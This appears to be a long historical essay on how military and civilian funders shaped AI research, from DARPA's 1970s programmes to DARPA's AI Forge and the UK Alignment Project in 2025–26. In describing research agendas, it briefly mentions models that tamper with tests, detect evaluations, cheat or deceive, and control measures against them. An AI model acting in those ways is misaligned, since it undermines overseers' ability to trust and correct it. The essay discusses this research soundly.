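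The Bakers moved to IBM in 1975, where their next program needed about an hour of mainframe time to decode one sentence. They founded Dragon Systems in 1982, won DARPA contracts from 1986 and released a continuous-speech product with a 23,000-word vocabulary in 1997. The research had partly moved to industry, which continued it while DARPA was largely absent from the field. The computer scientist Mark Stefik, quoted by the National Research Council, blamed the programme's end on "prematurely imposing short-term goals and milestones" on an underdeveloped field. The Bakers' history supports that judgement, because their method needed far more computing power than a five-year project could have had.

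DARPA resumed large-scale funding in 1984 and this time agreed the evaluation methods with researchers beforehand. It held annual tests with the National Bureau of Standards, and companies and universities from several countries took part. Participants quickly adopted whatever worked best, and the techniques soon reached commercial products. Annual testing may also have narrowed the range of methods, because a team with an unusual idea that needs years of development will probably do badly in next year's test, as the Bakers would have done in the early 1970s.

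### Britain's Lighthill report

British AI researchers lost support in the 1970s without any military relevance test. The Science Research Council, Britain's civilian funder of university science, asked Sir James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician at Cambridge with no expertise in AI, to review the field. His 1973 report supported both practical work on industrial automation and computer research that helped to explain the brain. It opposed funding for attempts to unite the two in a general science of machine intelligence, and it was especially critical of robotics.

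According to Haigh, the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's group at the University of Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in Britain. In accounts of the period, the report is commonly blamed for a collapse in British AI funding. Civilian control of funding did not protect these researchers' freedom to choose their questions. A funder can use an outside review to justify a decision it already wants to make, particularly when it chooses a single reviewer from another field.

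The Lighthill report's effect in the United States is disputed. It led the Pentagon to set up a panel on DARPA's AI research. The panel included leading AI researchers and raised some of the same questions as the report. Its work informed Heilmeier, and DARPA moved money out of robotics. This hurt SRI, which had built Shakey, a mobile robot that could plan its own actions. But Saul Amarel, who later ran DARPA's computing office, said the report "didn't affect this country".

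### Did the Mansfield Amendment cut AI funding?

It is not clear that the main American AI centres lost much money in the 1970s, though the Mansfield Amendment is often blamed for a fall in the country's AI funding in that decade. The National Research Council found that DARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much". The council based its history largely on published accounts and interviews with leaders of AI centres, who had no obvious reason to understate their losses. Its conclusion also fits the GAO's finding that ARPA rejected no projects under the amendment's test.

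Wider defence research budgets were already falling before the amendment, so it did not start the decline. The Pentagon's spending on basic research peaked in 1965–66 and had lost nearly half its real value by the mid-1970s, according to *Resurgent Militarism in Academia*, an article in the activist magazine Science for the People. The Vietnam War was squeezing research budgets within the Pentagon. Defence funding for mathematics and computer science reached its lowest point in two decades in 1975, five years after Congress relaxed the strict test. Haigh dates the restriction to 1973, which makes it seem closer to that low point than it was.

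Disappointing results better explain some of the losses. American funding for machine translation largely ended after a government-sponsored scientific panel issued a critical report in 1966, three years before the amendment. The speech programme ended because DARPA managers were not satisfied with its results. New managers mattered too, since Roberts and Heilmeier both wanted a more formal programme than Licklider had run.

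The AI community did not shrink either. Membership of SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society, was 1,241 in 1973, about twice its 1969 level, and reached 3,500 by mid-1978. Haigh uses these figures to argue that there was no general "AI winter" in the 1970s. Membership measures interest rather than research money, so a well-funded laboratory could have suffered while the group grew. But Haigh's explanation for the decade's gloomy reputation is persuasive. The few laboratories that had received ARPA's most generous terms felt any slowdown most, and their members were the most likely to write memoirs.

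The amendment had clearer effects on the terms of funding. Managers had to justify AI by its usefulness to the military, and some basic computing research moved to NSF. NSF's computing office raised its spending on basic research from $4.1 million in 1971 to $9 million in 1973, but this only partly made up for defence cuts. The office also lost its education programmes, and its total budget halved to $10 million in 1973.

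### Strategic Computing

DARPA promised specific military machines from its next large AI programme, Strategic Computing. Kahn and DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, presented it to Congress in 1983, when many Americans feared that Japan would overtake the United States in computing. The National Research Council's history gives the programme's planned cost as $600 million in one chapter and $1 billion over ten years in another.

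The programme had one main application for each service. The Army would get a vehicle that could drive itself across hostile terrain, the Air Force a "pilot's associate" that responded to spoken commands, and the Navy a system to help commanders manage battles. The Navy's system would use expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. DARPA wanted these applications to interest the services in AI and to direct research on vision, speech and faster computers. A university group working on vision could still choose its methods, but DARPA could now judge the work by whether it helped a vehicle stay on the road.

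The programme brought a great deal of new money into AI. The National Research Council reports these federal totals, in millions of dollars:

| Federal AI research | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 44.1 | 86 |
| Applied research outside Strategic Computing | 12.5 | 73 |
| Applied research in Strategic Computing | 49 | 115 |
| Total | 105.6 | 274 |

Spending on basic research nearly doubled, but its share of the total fell from 42 to 31 per cent. A researcher who said the field was becoming more applied and an official who said basic research had never had so much money could therefore both be right. The categories also exaggerate the difference between basic and applied research. DARPA budgeted the whole programme as applied, although its goals required fundamental advances.

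The programme assumed that existing methods would be ready for large-scale use once computers became faster. In 1984 Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, described a worst case in which this proved wrong, the vehicles failed, the money disappeared and everyone hurriedly changed "the names of their research projects to something else". Much of this came true. According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, Haigh's next column in the Communications of the ACM series, DARPA abandoned the autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987 and redirected its computing research towards high-performance machines for numerical work.

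Some of the research outlasted its intended application. Speech recognition made good progress, and vehicle research that DARPA had funded at Carnegie Mellon became an important foundation for later self-driving cars. Neural network research, which most AI specialists had dismissed, continued under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition". A count of projects labelled "AI" would therefore have missed research that later became central to the field.

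### The dispute over distortion

The best-known argument about whether military money distorts science concerns physics. In a 1987 article on American physics from 1940 to 1960, the historian Paul Forman argued that military funding had changed what the discipline was about. Physicists had turned towards techniques and devices useful to the armed forces, such as atomic clocks and masers (forerunners of the laser), while believing that they still controlled their own direction. Daniel Kevles, another historian, replied in 1990 that Forman was assuming physics had a true course from which it had been diverted. Kevles held that physics was whatever physicists did, and that military support was part of how the discipline had developed.

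Forman and Kevles could agree that the military influenced the mix of topics in physics and still disagree about whether this was distortion. Calling it distortion requires some idea of what physicists would have studied under another funder. The equivalent is even harder to establish for computing, because the military paid for much of the field from the start and there was no earlier civilian computer science to compare it with.

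Computing theorists had begun to worry about the same problem by the late 1980s. A committee of the Association for Computing Machinery's group for theoretical computer science reported that federal funding from the four main agencies had risen nearly tenfold since 1976, from more than $50 million to over $500 million. Prices roughly doubled over the period, so the real increase was close to fivefold. *Does DOD Funding Skew Computer Science Research?*, a news article in The Scientist on the preliminary report, says the committee raised serious questions about the possible harm from the Pentagon's very large share. The National Research Council later found that real federal spending on computer science rose fivefold between 1976 and 1995, and that about 60 per cent of the money came from the Pentagon.

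In 1986 Clark Thompson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calculated that NSF's share of funding for basic academic research in computer science had fallen from 69 per cent in 1976 to about 31 per cent in 1985. That year most of Berkeley's theorists had taken a 15 per cent cut in their NSF grant, and he concluded that even theorists would now have to apply to the Pentagon. He also thought that broad defence grants, which had once supported everything from AI to theory, had given way to programmes with narrower aims. Strategic Computing, for example, connected AI to hardware and left out traditional software.

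Thompson's figures end at an unusually low point for NSF. The National Research Council found that NSF usually provided 40 to 45 per cent of federal money for basic computer science research, except between 1983 and 1987. Thompson counted only academic research, so the two measures differ, but they suggest that part of the fall was temporary. He also wrongly predicted that the Pentagon's priorities would prevent the ARPANET from becoming a useful civilian network. NSF was already building networks for university researchers. Its national network absorbed the ARPANET in 1989 and became the backbone of the internet.

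His point about criticism has held up better. He wrote that computer scientists were reluctant to criticise Strategic Computing or the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile defence programme, because their field depended on the money. They expected both programmes to fall short of what Congress had been promised but to produce some useful science. This reluctance did not require contracts that forbade criticism. A researcher who doubted that the autonomous vehicle would work could keep quiet and continue to study vision.

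The National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999) takes a much more favourable view of federal money. Federal agencies had provided about 70 per cent of funding for university research in computer science since 1973. The number of new computer science PhDs rose from 19 in 1966 to more than 900 in 1995, and the council traces time-sharing, the internet and much of computer graphics to federally funded projects. It warns, though, that "constraining research too narrowly" can make researchers less willing to take risks. This is strong evidence that government helped the field grow, but weaker evidence that funding did not distort research, because the council worked from selected cases, mostly successes, and could not examine research that nobody funded.

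The council's best answer to the charge of distortion is that researchers had several agencies to choose from. Michael Stonebraker at Berkeley wanted to build a relational database, which stores information in linked tables. DARPA and the Office of Naval Research turned him down because the Pentagon was already supporting other database work. He then found funding from NSF and from two military sources, the Air Force's research office and another Navy office, and relational databases became a dominant technology.

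Two chip programmes also show how much conditions could vary within the Pentagon. DARPA's programme on very large-scale integrated circuits, which began in 1978, supported research only indirectly connected to defence and let researchers publish freely. It contributed to new processor designs and to companies such as Sun Microsystems. A separate Pentagon programme, launched in 1980, required direct defence relevance and restricted publication. It spent more than $900 million over the decade, but few of its chips reached military systems. The conditions do not fully explain this result, because the programme was trying to fix slow military purchasing, which research could not do. The first programme nonetheless shows that DARPA could still give researchers broad freedom well after 1969.

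ARPA's choice of universities may have shaped AI more than its military purposes did. Haigh identified seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977, and all eight of their authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford. The major textbooks of the period dealt entirely with symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to logical rules, and a leading one from 1983 dismissed neural networks in two sentences. The Navy had funded the most important early neural networks, so the military had no general objection to them. But when a few laboratories receive most of the money and train the people who write the textbooks, their preferences can come to define the field. A civilian funder would have created the same risk if it had concentrated its money in the same way.

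### Explainable AI and adversarial robustness

By the 2010s, defence agencies had practical reasons to pay for research that now counts as AI safety. Neural networks had become much better at recognising images and making decisions, but their users often could not tell why they produced a particular answer. DARPA announced its Explainable AI programme in 2016, and research began the following year under programme manager David Gunning. The programme aimed to develop systems that could explain their decisions while remaining accurate, so that military users would know when to trust them.

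The programme had two test problems. In one, an analyst had to decide whether to accept a system's findings about images, video and other data. In the other, an operator had to understand why an autonomous system had chosen its actions. Teams from universities and companies built explanation methods and tested them on people, measuring whether users were satisfied, could predict the system's behaviour and performed better at the task. In a retrospective published in 2021, the year the programme ended, Gunning and colleagues reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved performance only when the task was difficult enough for them to help.

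These military needs influenced what counted as a good explanation. An analyst deciding whether to rely on an answer may need only a short, convincing account. A safety researcher checking whether a model is pursuing a hidden aim needs an account that matches the model's internal computation, even if only specialists can follow it. The two goals overlap, but an explanation can increase a user's trust without accurately describing what the model did.

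In 2019, DARPA announced its other main safety research programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception. Researchers had already found that tiny changes to an image, invisible to a person, could make a neural network misidentify it. The military concern was that an enemy might use this weakness to hide a vehicle or make a harmless object look like a target. The programme supported theory about why models are vulnerable, defences against broad classes of attack, and public tools for testing those defences under realistic conditions. A university group that already studied these attacks could join without changing its research question, although it might have to test its methods on military scenarios.

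*Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) is more critical of such funding. It examines the Pentagon's calls for research proposals from 2007 to 2023, concentrating on those addressed to AI researchers, and describes the funding as "enlistment". The calls are good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted from universities, but not of whether teams redirected their research or only relabelled it. In robustness, at least, academic and company researchers had established the problem several years before DARPA announced its programme.

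## AI Forge and the American government's list of safety problems

In 2023 NSF opened an AI safety programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. It covered any system with a component trained on data, such as the vision system of a self-driving car. Part of its $20 million came from Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder with a long-standing interest in the dangers of advanced AI, and its partner foundation Good Ventures. Applicants could propose ways to test systems under rare and extreme conditions, monitor them for unexpected behaviour after release, or examine a trained model's internal logic for faults that outside tests would miss. They had to specify what "safe" meant for their system and support it with experiments or mathematical proof. NSF announced its first awards, worth $10.9 million, in autumn 2023.

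NSF's call excluded projects that would make a system safer mainly by making it better at its ordinary task. For example, a car with better vision hits fewer pedestrians, but carmakers already have a commercial reason to pay for that improvement. The rule directed public money towards problems that would remain after systems improved. The scientist studying why models tamper with tests could have applied to this programme with little change to the proposal.

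The programme was a small part of NSF's work on AI. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of NSF's budget request for fiscal 2026, puts the agency's AI funding at about $636 million in fiscal 2024 and requests $655 million. The chapter lists "explainability and robustness" among the topics NSF will support but mentions neither safety nor the 2023 programme. Because the chapter is short, the omission is weak evidence that NSF had lost interest.

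The proposed budget would cut AI funding at NSF's computing directorate, which ran Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, from $342 million to $285 million. It would raise AI funding in biology from $20 million to $50 million and in the earth sciences from $2 million to $24 million. If Congress approved it, more of the money would probably go to scientists who use AI and less to those who study how it works.

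### Two new names for the AI Safety Institute

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Will Knight reported in *Wired* in March 2025 that NIST had sent the institute's outside partners, who included university researchers, a revised cooperation agreement. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills partners were supposed to contribute, and it asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The agreements gave partners a role in joint work but paid them nothing, so the new wording did not cut anyone's grant. But university scientists could see from it which words to avoid if they wanted to work with the government.

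In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). In his announcement, quoted in CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of" national security. But national security was prominent among the new centre's duties. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, these included identifying AI capabilities that could aid cyberattacks or help with biological and chemical weapons, and evaluating foreign AI systems. The centre would also develop evaluations with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

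In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, an article for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie described the change as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". That is fairly accurate for the testing of dangerous capabilities, which continued, but less so for fairness, which NIST had already removed from its partners' agreement.

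US CAISI's second renaming, in autumn 2026, appears to have changed only its name. NIST (2025) had introduced the centre as industry's main government contact for testing and research on "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems". NIST's web page for the renamed centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeats this description with "SI" in place of "AI".

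Other agencies made the same substitution. NASA's page *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024; updated November 2026) attributes the agency's new wording to the executive order "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence" of 29 September 2026. NSF's page on its research priorities, *Super Intelligence*, now calls the agency a major funder of "SI research". Keyword counts of American grants will therefore show a sudden fall in AI research in late 2026, even if the research itself does not change.

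### A programme led by DARPA

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, four months after the *Wired* report. The plan pointed out that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and in other work where lives are at stake. It recommended that DARPA lead a programme on interpretability, control and robustness, together with US CAISI and NSF. The administration had dropped the phrase "AI safety" from one set of agreements and then adopted three of the field's main subjects as national priorities. The larger change was that a defence agency would lead the research, whereas NSF, a civilian agency, had run the 2023 programme with charitable partners.

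The result was AI Forge. DARPA placed it in the Information Processing Techniques Office, which shares its name with the office Licklider headed in the 1960s. Matthew Marge is AI Forge's programme manager.

Officials began with a workshop in January 2026, where they asked eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies to agree on the most important problems in using AI for national security. DARPA and NSF published the resulting list on 1 June. It also drew on the Action Plan and on conversations with the people who wrote the plan. Official accounts of the workshop mention companies and government but no universities. Academics could apply to solve the problems but seem to have had little part in choosing them.

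The list contains 15 challenges, five under each of the plan's three headings. Each challenge is a question with a page or less of background. Under interpretability, for example, researchers might look for the cause of a failure that appears only after an AI system has taken a long series of actions. Under control, they might find ways to stop a system and send it back to its task. Under adversarial robustness, they might protect a model from an enemy who has planted false material in its training data.

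AI Forge's list of 15 challenges makes relevance simpler to judge than it was under Section 203. In 1970, officials had to find a military function for each project after a scientist had proposed it. For AI Forge, officials decided what was relevant before anyone applied, so a proposal that answers one of the challenges already has an official military purpose. But a scientist with a good idea that fits none of the challenges has no way to argue for it.

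### What universities offered

On the day the list appeared, DARPA also asked universities what they could contribute, giving them three weeks to answer its request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026). Each university could send one response, authorised by its provost or vice president for research, and DARPA would not read submissions from individual professors. Universities had to rank the three headings by interest and state whether they could support classified research and whether they had ever signed a subcontract containing the government's standard terms within 30 days. DARPA expected to share project results among participants, and told universities that would not accept this not to take part.

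The University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information* (2026), a notice to its staff, invited researchers to choose which of the three headings their work supported. They could describe their achievements under those headings in up to 250 words, including any collaboration with the defence industry. A professor who had studied image recognition for hospitals could now appear in a file on national security without having changed any experiments. The notice covered only existing work, so researchers were relabelling it, or at most writing a new description of research that already fitted.

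DARPA received nearly 130 responses. They are weak evidence of the "urgent, nationwide demand" for the programme that DARPA took them to prove, because DARPA had mentioned awards of $750,000 to $3 million or more, and a university could express interest by filling in an eight-page document. The number of responses shows that few of these universities' administrations objected to the military purpose strongly enough to pass up a chance at the money, but not how many of their researchers would have chosen these problems.

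### The first round of projects

GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, describes a two-stage selection process in *About AI Forge*. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, collects short proposals, called abstracts, from universities and passes them to the AI Forge Governing Council. The council invites some teams to present their projects at a Pitch Day and then picks the winners. Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. The team has 12 months to do the research and demonstrate its results to the council.

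DARPA leads the council and NSF co-leads it, according to a diagram in the conference talk *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026). The diagram also includes an advisory board for the AI companies and another for national security. GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors, and all except NSF and US CAISI are defence or intelligence organisations. The published steps do not include a panel of outside academics like those NSF uses for its ordinary grants. NSF staff have a strong say in AI Forge, but the process is much closer to DARPA's traditions than to NSF's.

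The first round had these terms:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Money | At most $1.5 million per project, including overheads but not computing |
| Length | 12 months |
| Applications | One abstract per university, on one challenge |
| Lead researcher | At least 20 per cent of working time; US citizens and permanent residents only |
| Computing | Cloud computing or model credits, which teams request separately |
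| Results | Permissive open-source licence, preferably Apache 2.0 |

The limit of one abstract means that a university has to choose among its own researchers. A large computer science department may have a dozen groups that could answer one of the challenges, but the administration can endorse only one. If a university sends several abstracts, Riverside evaluates only the first that follows the rules. A researcher can therefore be eliminated before anyone at DARPA or NSF has seen the idea, and no public record will show it. The researcher can still join another university's team, because that does not count towards the limit.

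The rule also prevents a few famous laboratories from flooding the competition. In August 2026 the forum had 129 member institutions, including the military academy at West Point and many universities without a long history in AI. Of the three AI centres that ARPA favoured in the 1960s, MIT and Carnegie Mellon were members, but Stanford was not listed.

A permissive open-source licence lets anyone copy, change and sell the results, usually on condition that they keep the copyright notice. A hospital could use a testing tool that a team built for the Air Force, and so could an AI company that paid nothing for it. Requiring this licence is generous to the public by the standards of defence research, though it cannot affect which tools the teams build.

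The website listed no active projects in late August, after applications for the first round had closed. No public list of winners seems to have appeared by early December 2026, although Riverside may have signed subcontracts without announcing them. DARPA said in June that it expected "several" awards a year. Seven awards of the maximum size would cost $10.5 million, about as much as NSF's first awards for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. AI Forge may therefore be no larger than the civilian programme, excluding the value of the computing.

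### A list that changes every six months

DARPA and NSF planned to revise the challenges every six months because the technology changes quickly. The first revision replaced the 15 challenges with nine, which GovSignals listed under four headings by late November 2026. One heading, AI Assurance, was new and concerns whether officials can justify continuing to trust a system as conditions change.

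Some of the old challenges reappear in the new list. Evaluating AI systems that make scientific discoveries has moved from interpretability to assurance. Keeping an AI agent within authorised limits and checking that people can redirect it both remain. Controlling AI systems that carry out research and development by themselves is now a separate challenge, whereas the first list included this danger only within broader ones. Two of the original subjects have no obvious successor among the nine titles: automatically producing explanations for large models, and recording where each part of an AI system came from.

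Revising the list often is useful in AI, where a five-year plan can be obsolete in its second year, but it makes research harder to sustain. A team that wins a 12-month project will probably see the list change twice before it finishes, and to keep receiving AI Forge money it will have to fit its next proposal to the list at that time. Universities that lose can apply again, but according to GovSignals, their revised ideas must fit the new challenges. A doctoral student needs about five years of support, a period that spans about ten versions of the list. The student can change topics as the list changes, find another funder, or describe one long project differently each time.

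ARPA's early computing managers did the opposite, offering long contracts with loose objectives. AI Forge's schedule is much shorter than even the 1970s speech programme's, and the Bakers would have had little to demonstrate from their statistical method after 12 months.

### The challenges compared with an academic agenda

Academics had drawn up their own lists of safety problems before AI Forge. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), by Anwar, Saparov, Rando and colleagues, is one of the broadest. It sets out 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions about the models behind chatbots. The table compares its main subjects with AI Forge's first list.

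| Subject | Anwar and colleagues | AI Forge, first list |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Training does not reliably produce aligned models | Models should follow the operator's intent and ask for help when unsure |
| Explanations | Tools for interpreting models may give a false picture | Operators should be able to predict and audit what a model does |
| Evaluation | Test results are often biased or misleading | Test results should predict performance on real missions |
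| Attacks | Users can trick models, and bad data can corrupt them | Models should withstand the same methods in the hands of an enemy |
| Groups of AI agents | Safe agents may be unsafe together | The group should complete its mission even if an enemy subverts some members |
| Values | It is unclear whose values models should follow | No challenge |
| Economic effects and governance | Both need research | No challenge |

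The overlap is large. None of AI Forge's 15 titles contains the word "alignment" or "safety", but the first challenge listed under "control" is alignment research. It concerns training rewards that fail to capture what people intended, and models that learn a wrong goal that becomes apparent only in a new situation. The imaginary scientist had the same two explanations for test tampering. Other challenges cover models that behave well because they detect a test, explanations that sound convincing but are wrong, and ways for people to judge work beyond their expertise. An academic who already studied any of these subjects could apply without changing their research question.

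AI Forge also uses the word "control" more broadly than most safety researchers, who usually reserve it for precautions against systems with bad aims. The programme's definition covers any technique for building systems that reliably carry out human intent, including giving them good aims. In this case the government relabelled the research, much as Pentagon officials once wrote the military descriptions of Stanford's physics.

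In some places, the different wording also changes the research problem. In AI Forge, the person whose wishes count is nearly always an operator with a mission and little time. The program calls for limits on what an agent can do, for instance, but "without degrading mission effectiveness". Anwar and colleagues treat the conflict between safety and performance as an open question, and one possible answer is to accept a much less capable system. A team in AI Forge could measure the same conflict, but a solution that made the system too slow for combat would have failed the challenge as written.

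The challenge on continual learning concerns systems that keep learning from new data while in use. An enemy can corrupt them gradually by feeding them false information. Safety researchers could reasonably ask whether anyone should use such systems in combat at all, but the list already states that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks", and asks researchers to reduce the risks. A team might still discover that no defence works, and its licence would let others build on the result. But it could not easily win a project by proposing to test whether the benefits do outweigh the risks.

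The omissions follow from the same point of view. If a model's purpose is to do what its operator intends, then a model that helps an operator do something terrible has worked correctly. None of the 15 challenges covers operators with bad intentions, or how a model should weigh its operator's wishes against those of the people its actions affect. The list also omits the effects of AI on employment and how governments might regulate AI developers. DARPA is not an obvious funder for most of these subjects, so their absence is a problem only if nobody else funds them.

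One challenge, AI for scientific discovery, is also broader than safety. Researchers would develop ways to check a system's findings, but the programme is also meant to advance systems that plan and carry out research. NSF's 2023 rule would have excluded a project that made systems more capable and treated any gain in safety as a by-product. AI Forge has no such rule, and its stated hypothesis is that the research will speed up AI adoption by industry and federal agencies.

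### Neglected problems and military purposes

DARPA and NSF justify the programme by saying that industry neglects these problems because they have no immediate commercial use. Marge's slides are blunter: "The market will not solve this organically". The argument is convincing for the most military problems on the list, since few companies would pay to find out how a group of AI agents can finish a mission after an enemy has captured some of them.

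It is less convincing for the three headings as a whole. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all employ interpretability researchers, and any company that sells AI agents has good reason to keep them under control. Charitable funders are interested too. Schmidt Sciences, for example, has offered academics money to find ways of detecting deceptive reasoning in language models. The eight companies at the workshop also had an interest in the outcome, because a company that helps decide which problems industry is neglecting may name those it wants someone else to solve, especially if the solutions will be free to use. DARPA advertises this benefit, telling companies that they can draw on "the brainpower of the nation's top university talent".

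The better argument for AI Forge is that it promises university researchers frontier models and enough computing power to study them. Academics seldom have that much computing power, or the access that company staff have to the models' internal workings, though the published terms do not specify how much of those workings a team will be able to see. For a university group that studies test tampering, the models and computing power could be worth more than the $1.5 million. Some alignment researchers have also welcomed the programme because they think armed forces will use AI regardless and should have the benefit of alignment research when they do.

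The strongest argument against the programme concerns its choice of questions. Widder and colleagues described earlier Pentagon calls to AI researchers as "enlistment", and AI Forge fits that description better than most of its predecessors because even its civilian co-sponsor, NSF, presents the work in military terms. Erwin Gianchandani, NSF's head of technology and partnerships, called it an effort to "catalyze AI innovation for national security". Researchers who object to military work can still turn from DARPA to NSF's ordinary grants to study the same problem, but they cannot avoid the military by applying to this programme. The administration has also asked for less AI money for the directorate that awards most of NSF's ordinary grants in computing.

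The military purpose will affect the science more in some challenges than in others. A study of what causes a model's decisions could use the same models and experiments whether the eventual users are military or civilian. Tests that predict performance on missions need realistic missions, and Marge's diagram lists "operationally-relevant data" among the resources for projects. A team that spends a year building tests around such data will have tools that suit the armed forces best, even under an open licence. This kind of project is close to redirection, whereas the study of model decisions is close to relabelling. Once DARPA names the winners, outsiders will be able to tell which kind each project is by comparing the team's experiments with those it was running before June 2026.

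## The UK's Alignment Project and pooled public funding

The Alignment Project is a British-led grant programme for alignment research. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), launched it in July 2025 with money from governments, AI companies, investors and charities. Researchers in any country could apply, usually for between £50,000 and £1 million. AI Forge covered alignment under the heading of "control", but this programme was explicitly for alignment research, so the scientist who wants to know why models tamper with tests could have applied without redescribing the proposal.

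### From Safety to Security

The institute was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, according to *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026). The government said at the time that the renamed institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A researcher who measured racial bias in hiring software, for example, therefore lost a possible funder. A much larger programme for alignment researchers soon followed.

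The Challenge Fund, which the institute opened in March 2025, already reflected the new priorities. According to the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page, applicants had to propose research that "aligns with AISI's remit". The fund concentrated on four security challenges, including misuse of AI and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, but was also open to other ideas about safe and secure AI.

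| | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| Usual grant | £50,000 to £200,000 | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Money from | UK AISI | UK AISI and its partners |
| Open to | Universities and nonprofits | Universities, nonprofits and companies |
| Relevance test | Fits the institute's remit | Addresses alignment or control |

The Challenge Fund also asked for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". This condition is unusual because, if assessors enforced it, it would exclude scientists who merely relabel experiments they planned to run anyway. But assessors can hardly check what an applicant would have done without the grant, and every applicant has a reason to say the work depends on it.

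### How the fund grew

The Alignment Project began with a little over £15 million. Its first partners included Amazon Web Services (AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business), Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and two British public funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, said the initial sum "doesn't seem huge" and was presumably less than Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in a year.

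The fund reached £27 million in February 2026, when OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI Safety Institute and several philanthropic and investment funds joined. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts the company's grant at $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million. That was about a fifth of the fund and nearly half of the new money. Most of the other partners' contributions are not public, so it is unclear how much of the £27 million came from taxpayers.

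The Alignment Project ran one competition, but the money came from several sources rather than from a single account controlled by the institute. The nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy, for example, helped administer OpenAI's grant. A researcher's conditions depended on which source paid. Projects that DSIT paid for used the department's funding agreement, while other funders could use agreements with different terms. Companies that applied could receive venture capital in return for a share of the business.

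### Canada's four projects

Canada, for example, contributed through CIFAR, a research organisation that receives public and private money and runs the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. CIFAR offered up to C$1 million for Canadian research when the competition opened (Davidson, 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*). It then funded four of the chosen projects through its own programme.

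Each of the four projects received C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The first year cost C$660,000, so the remaining C$340,000 of the C$1 million would extend only two projects at the same rate.

Two of the projects deal with how models misbehave. Linglong Kong at the University of Alberta is studying whether further training can reliably correct a model that has started to cheat or deceive after its release. Bei Jiang, also at Alberta, wants to estimate the probability of very rare failures. A model that fails once in ten million conversations will almost certainly pass a test of 100,000, so Jiang plans to use statistical methods that other fields use to study rare events. Amii, the Alberta research institute where both are fellows, says AI researchers have underused these methods (Amii, 2026).

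Zhijing Jin at the University of Toronto is using game theory to look for provable limits on how groups of AI agents can misbehave. Yonatan Kahn, also at Toronto, proposed testing theories of how AI learns on simulated data from particle physics. Researchers know exactly how they generated such data, so they can check whether a model has learned the underlying quantities or only surface patterns. The proposal's connection to alignment takes several steps, like the military justifications that MacArthur offered for basic physics in 1970, but this time the funder had invited people from distant fields to apply.

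### The published agenda

Applicants could address either of two broad questions from the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*. The first, control, was how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them. The second, alignment, was how to design systems that do not attempt such actions. Both questions refer to actions that "pose risks to our collective security", a phrase that fits the institute's new name but excludes very little alignment research.

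Under these questions, the institute listed more specific problems for mathematicians, economists, cognitive scientists and others. When it published the list, it said in *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* that it had deliberately chosen areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates". It also admitted that some areas had more detail because its own teams or collaborators had worked on them. Many of the alignment questions concerned scalable oversight, or ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges the argument.

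The institute said the extra detail did not indicate importance, and that it would consider good ideas outside the list. This policy is much more open than AI Forge's fixed list. But the detail makes some proposals easier to write. A computer scientist who chooses to work on debate can start from a list of open problems that the likely assessors understand well, while someone with a new approach has to explain both the problem and why it matters.

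### How 800 applications became 60 projects

The first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The winners came from eight countries, according to the UK government announcement *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

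Most of the selection happened at the first stage. Fewer than one in 13 applications succeeded overall, but about six in ten of those shortlisted did. Applicants first described the problem in up to 500 words, the planned results in up to 500 and the budget in up to 200. Research sponsors, experts working for the institute, judged these proposals. The published timetable gave them a week after the deadline to produce a shortlist. They may have taken longer, since the institute announced the awards three months later than planned.

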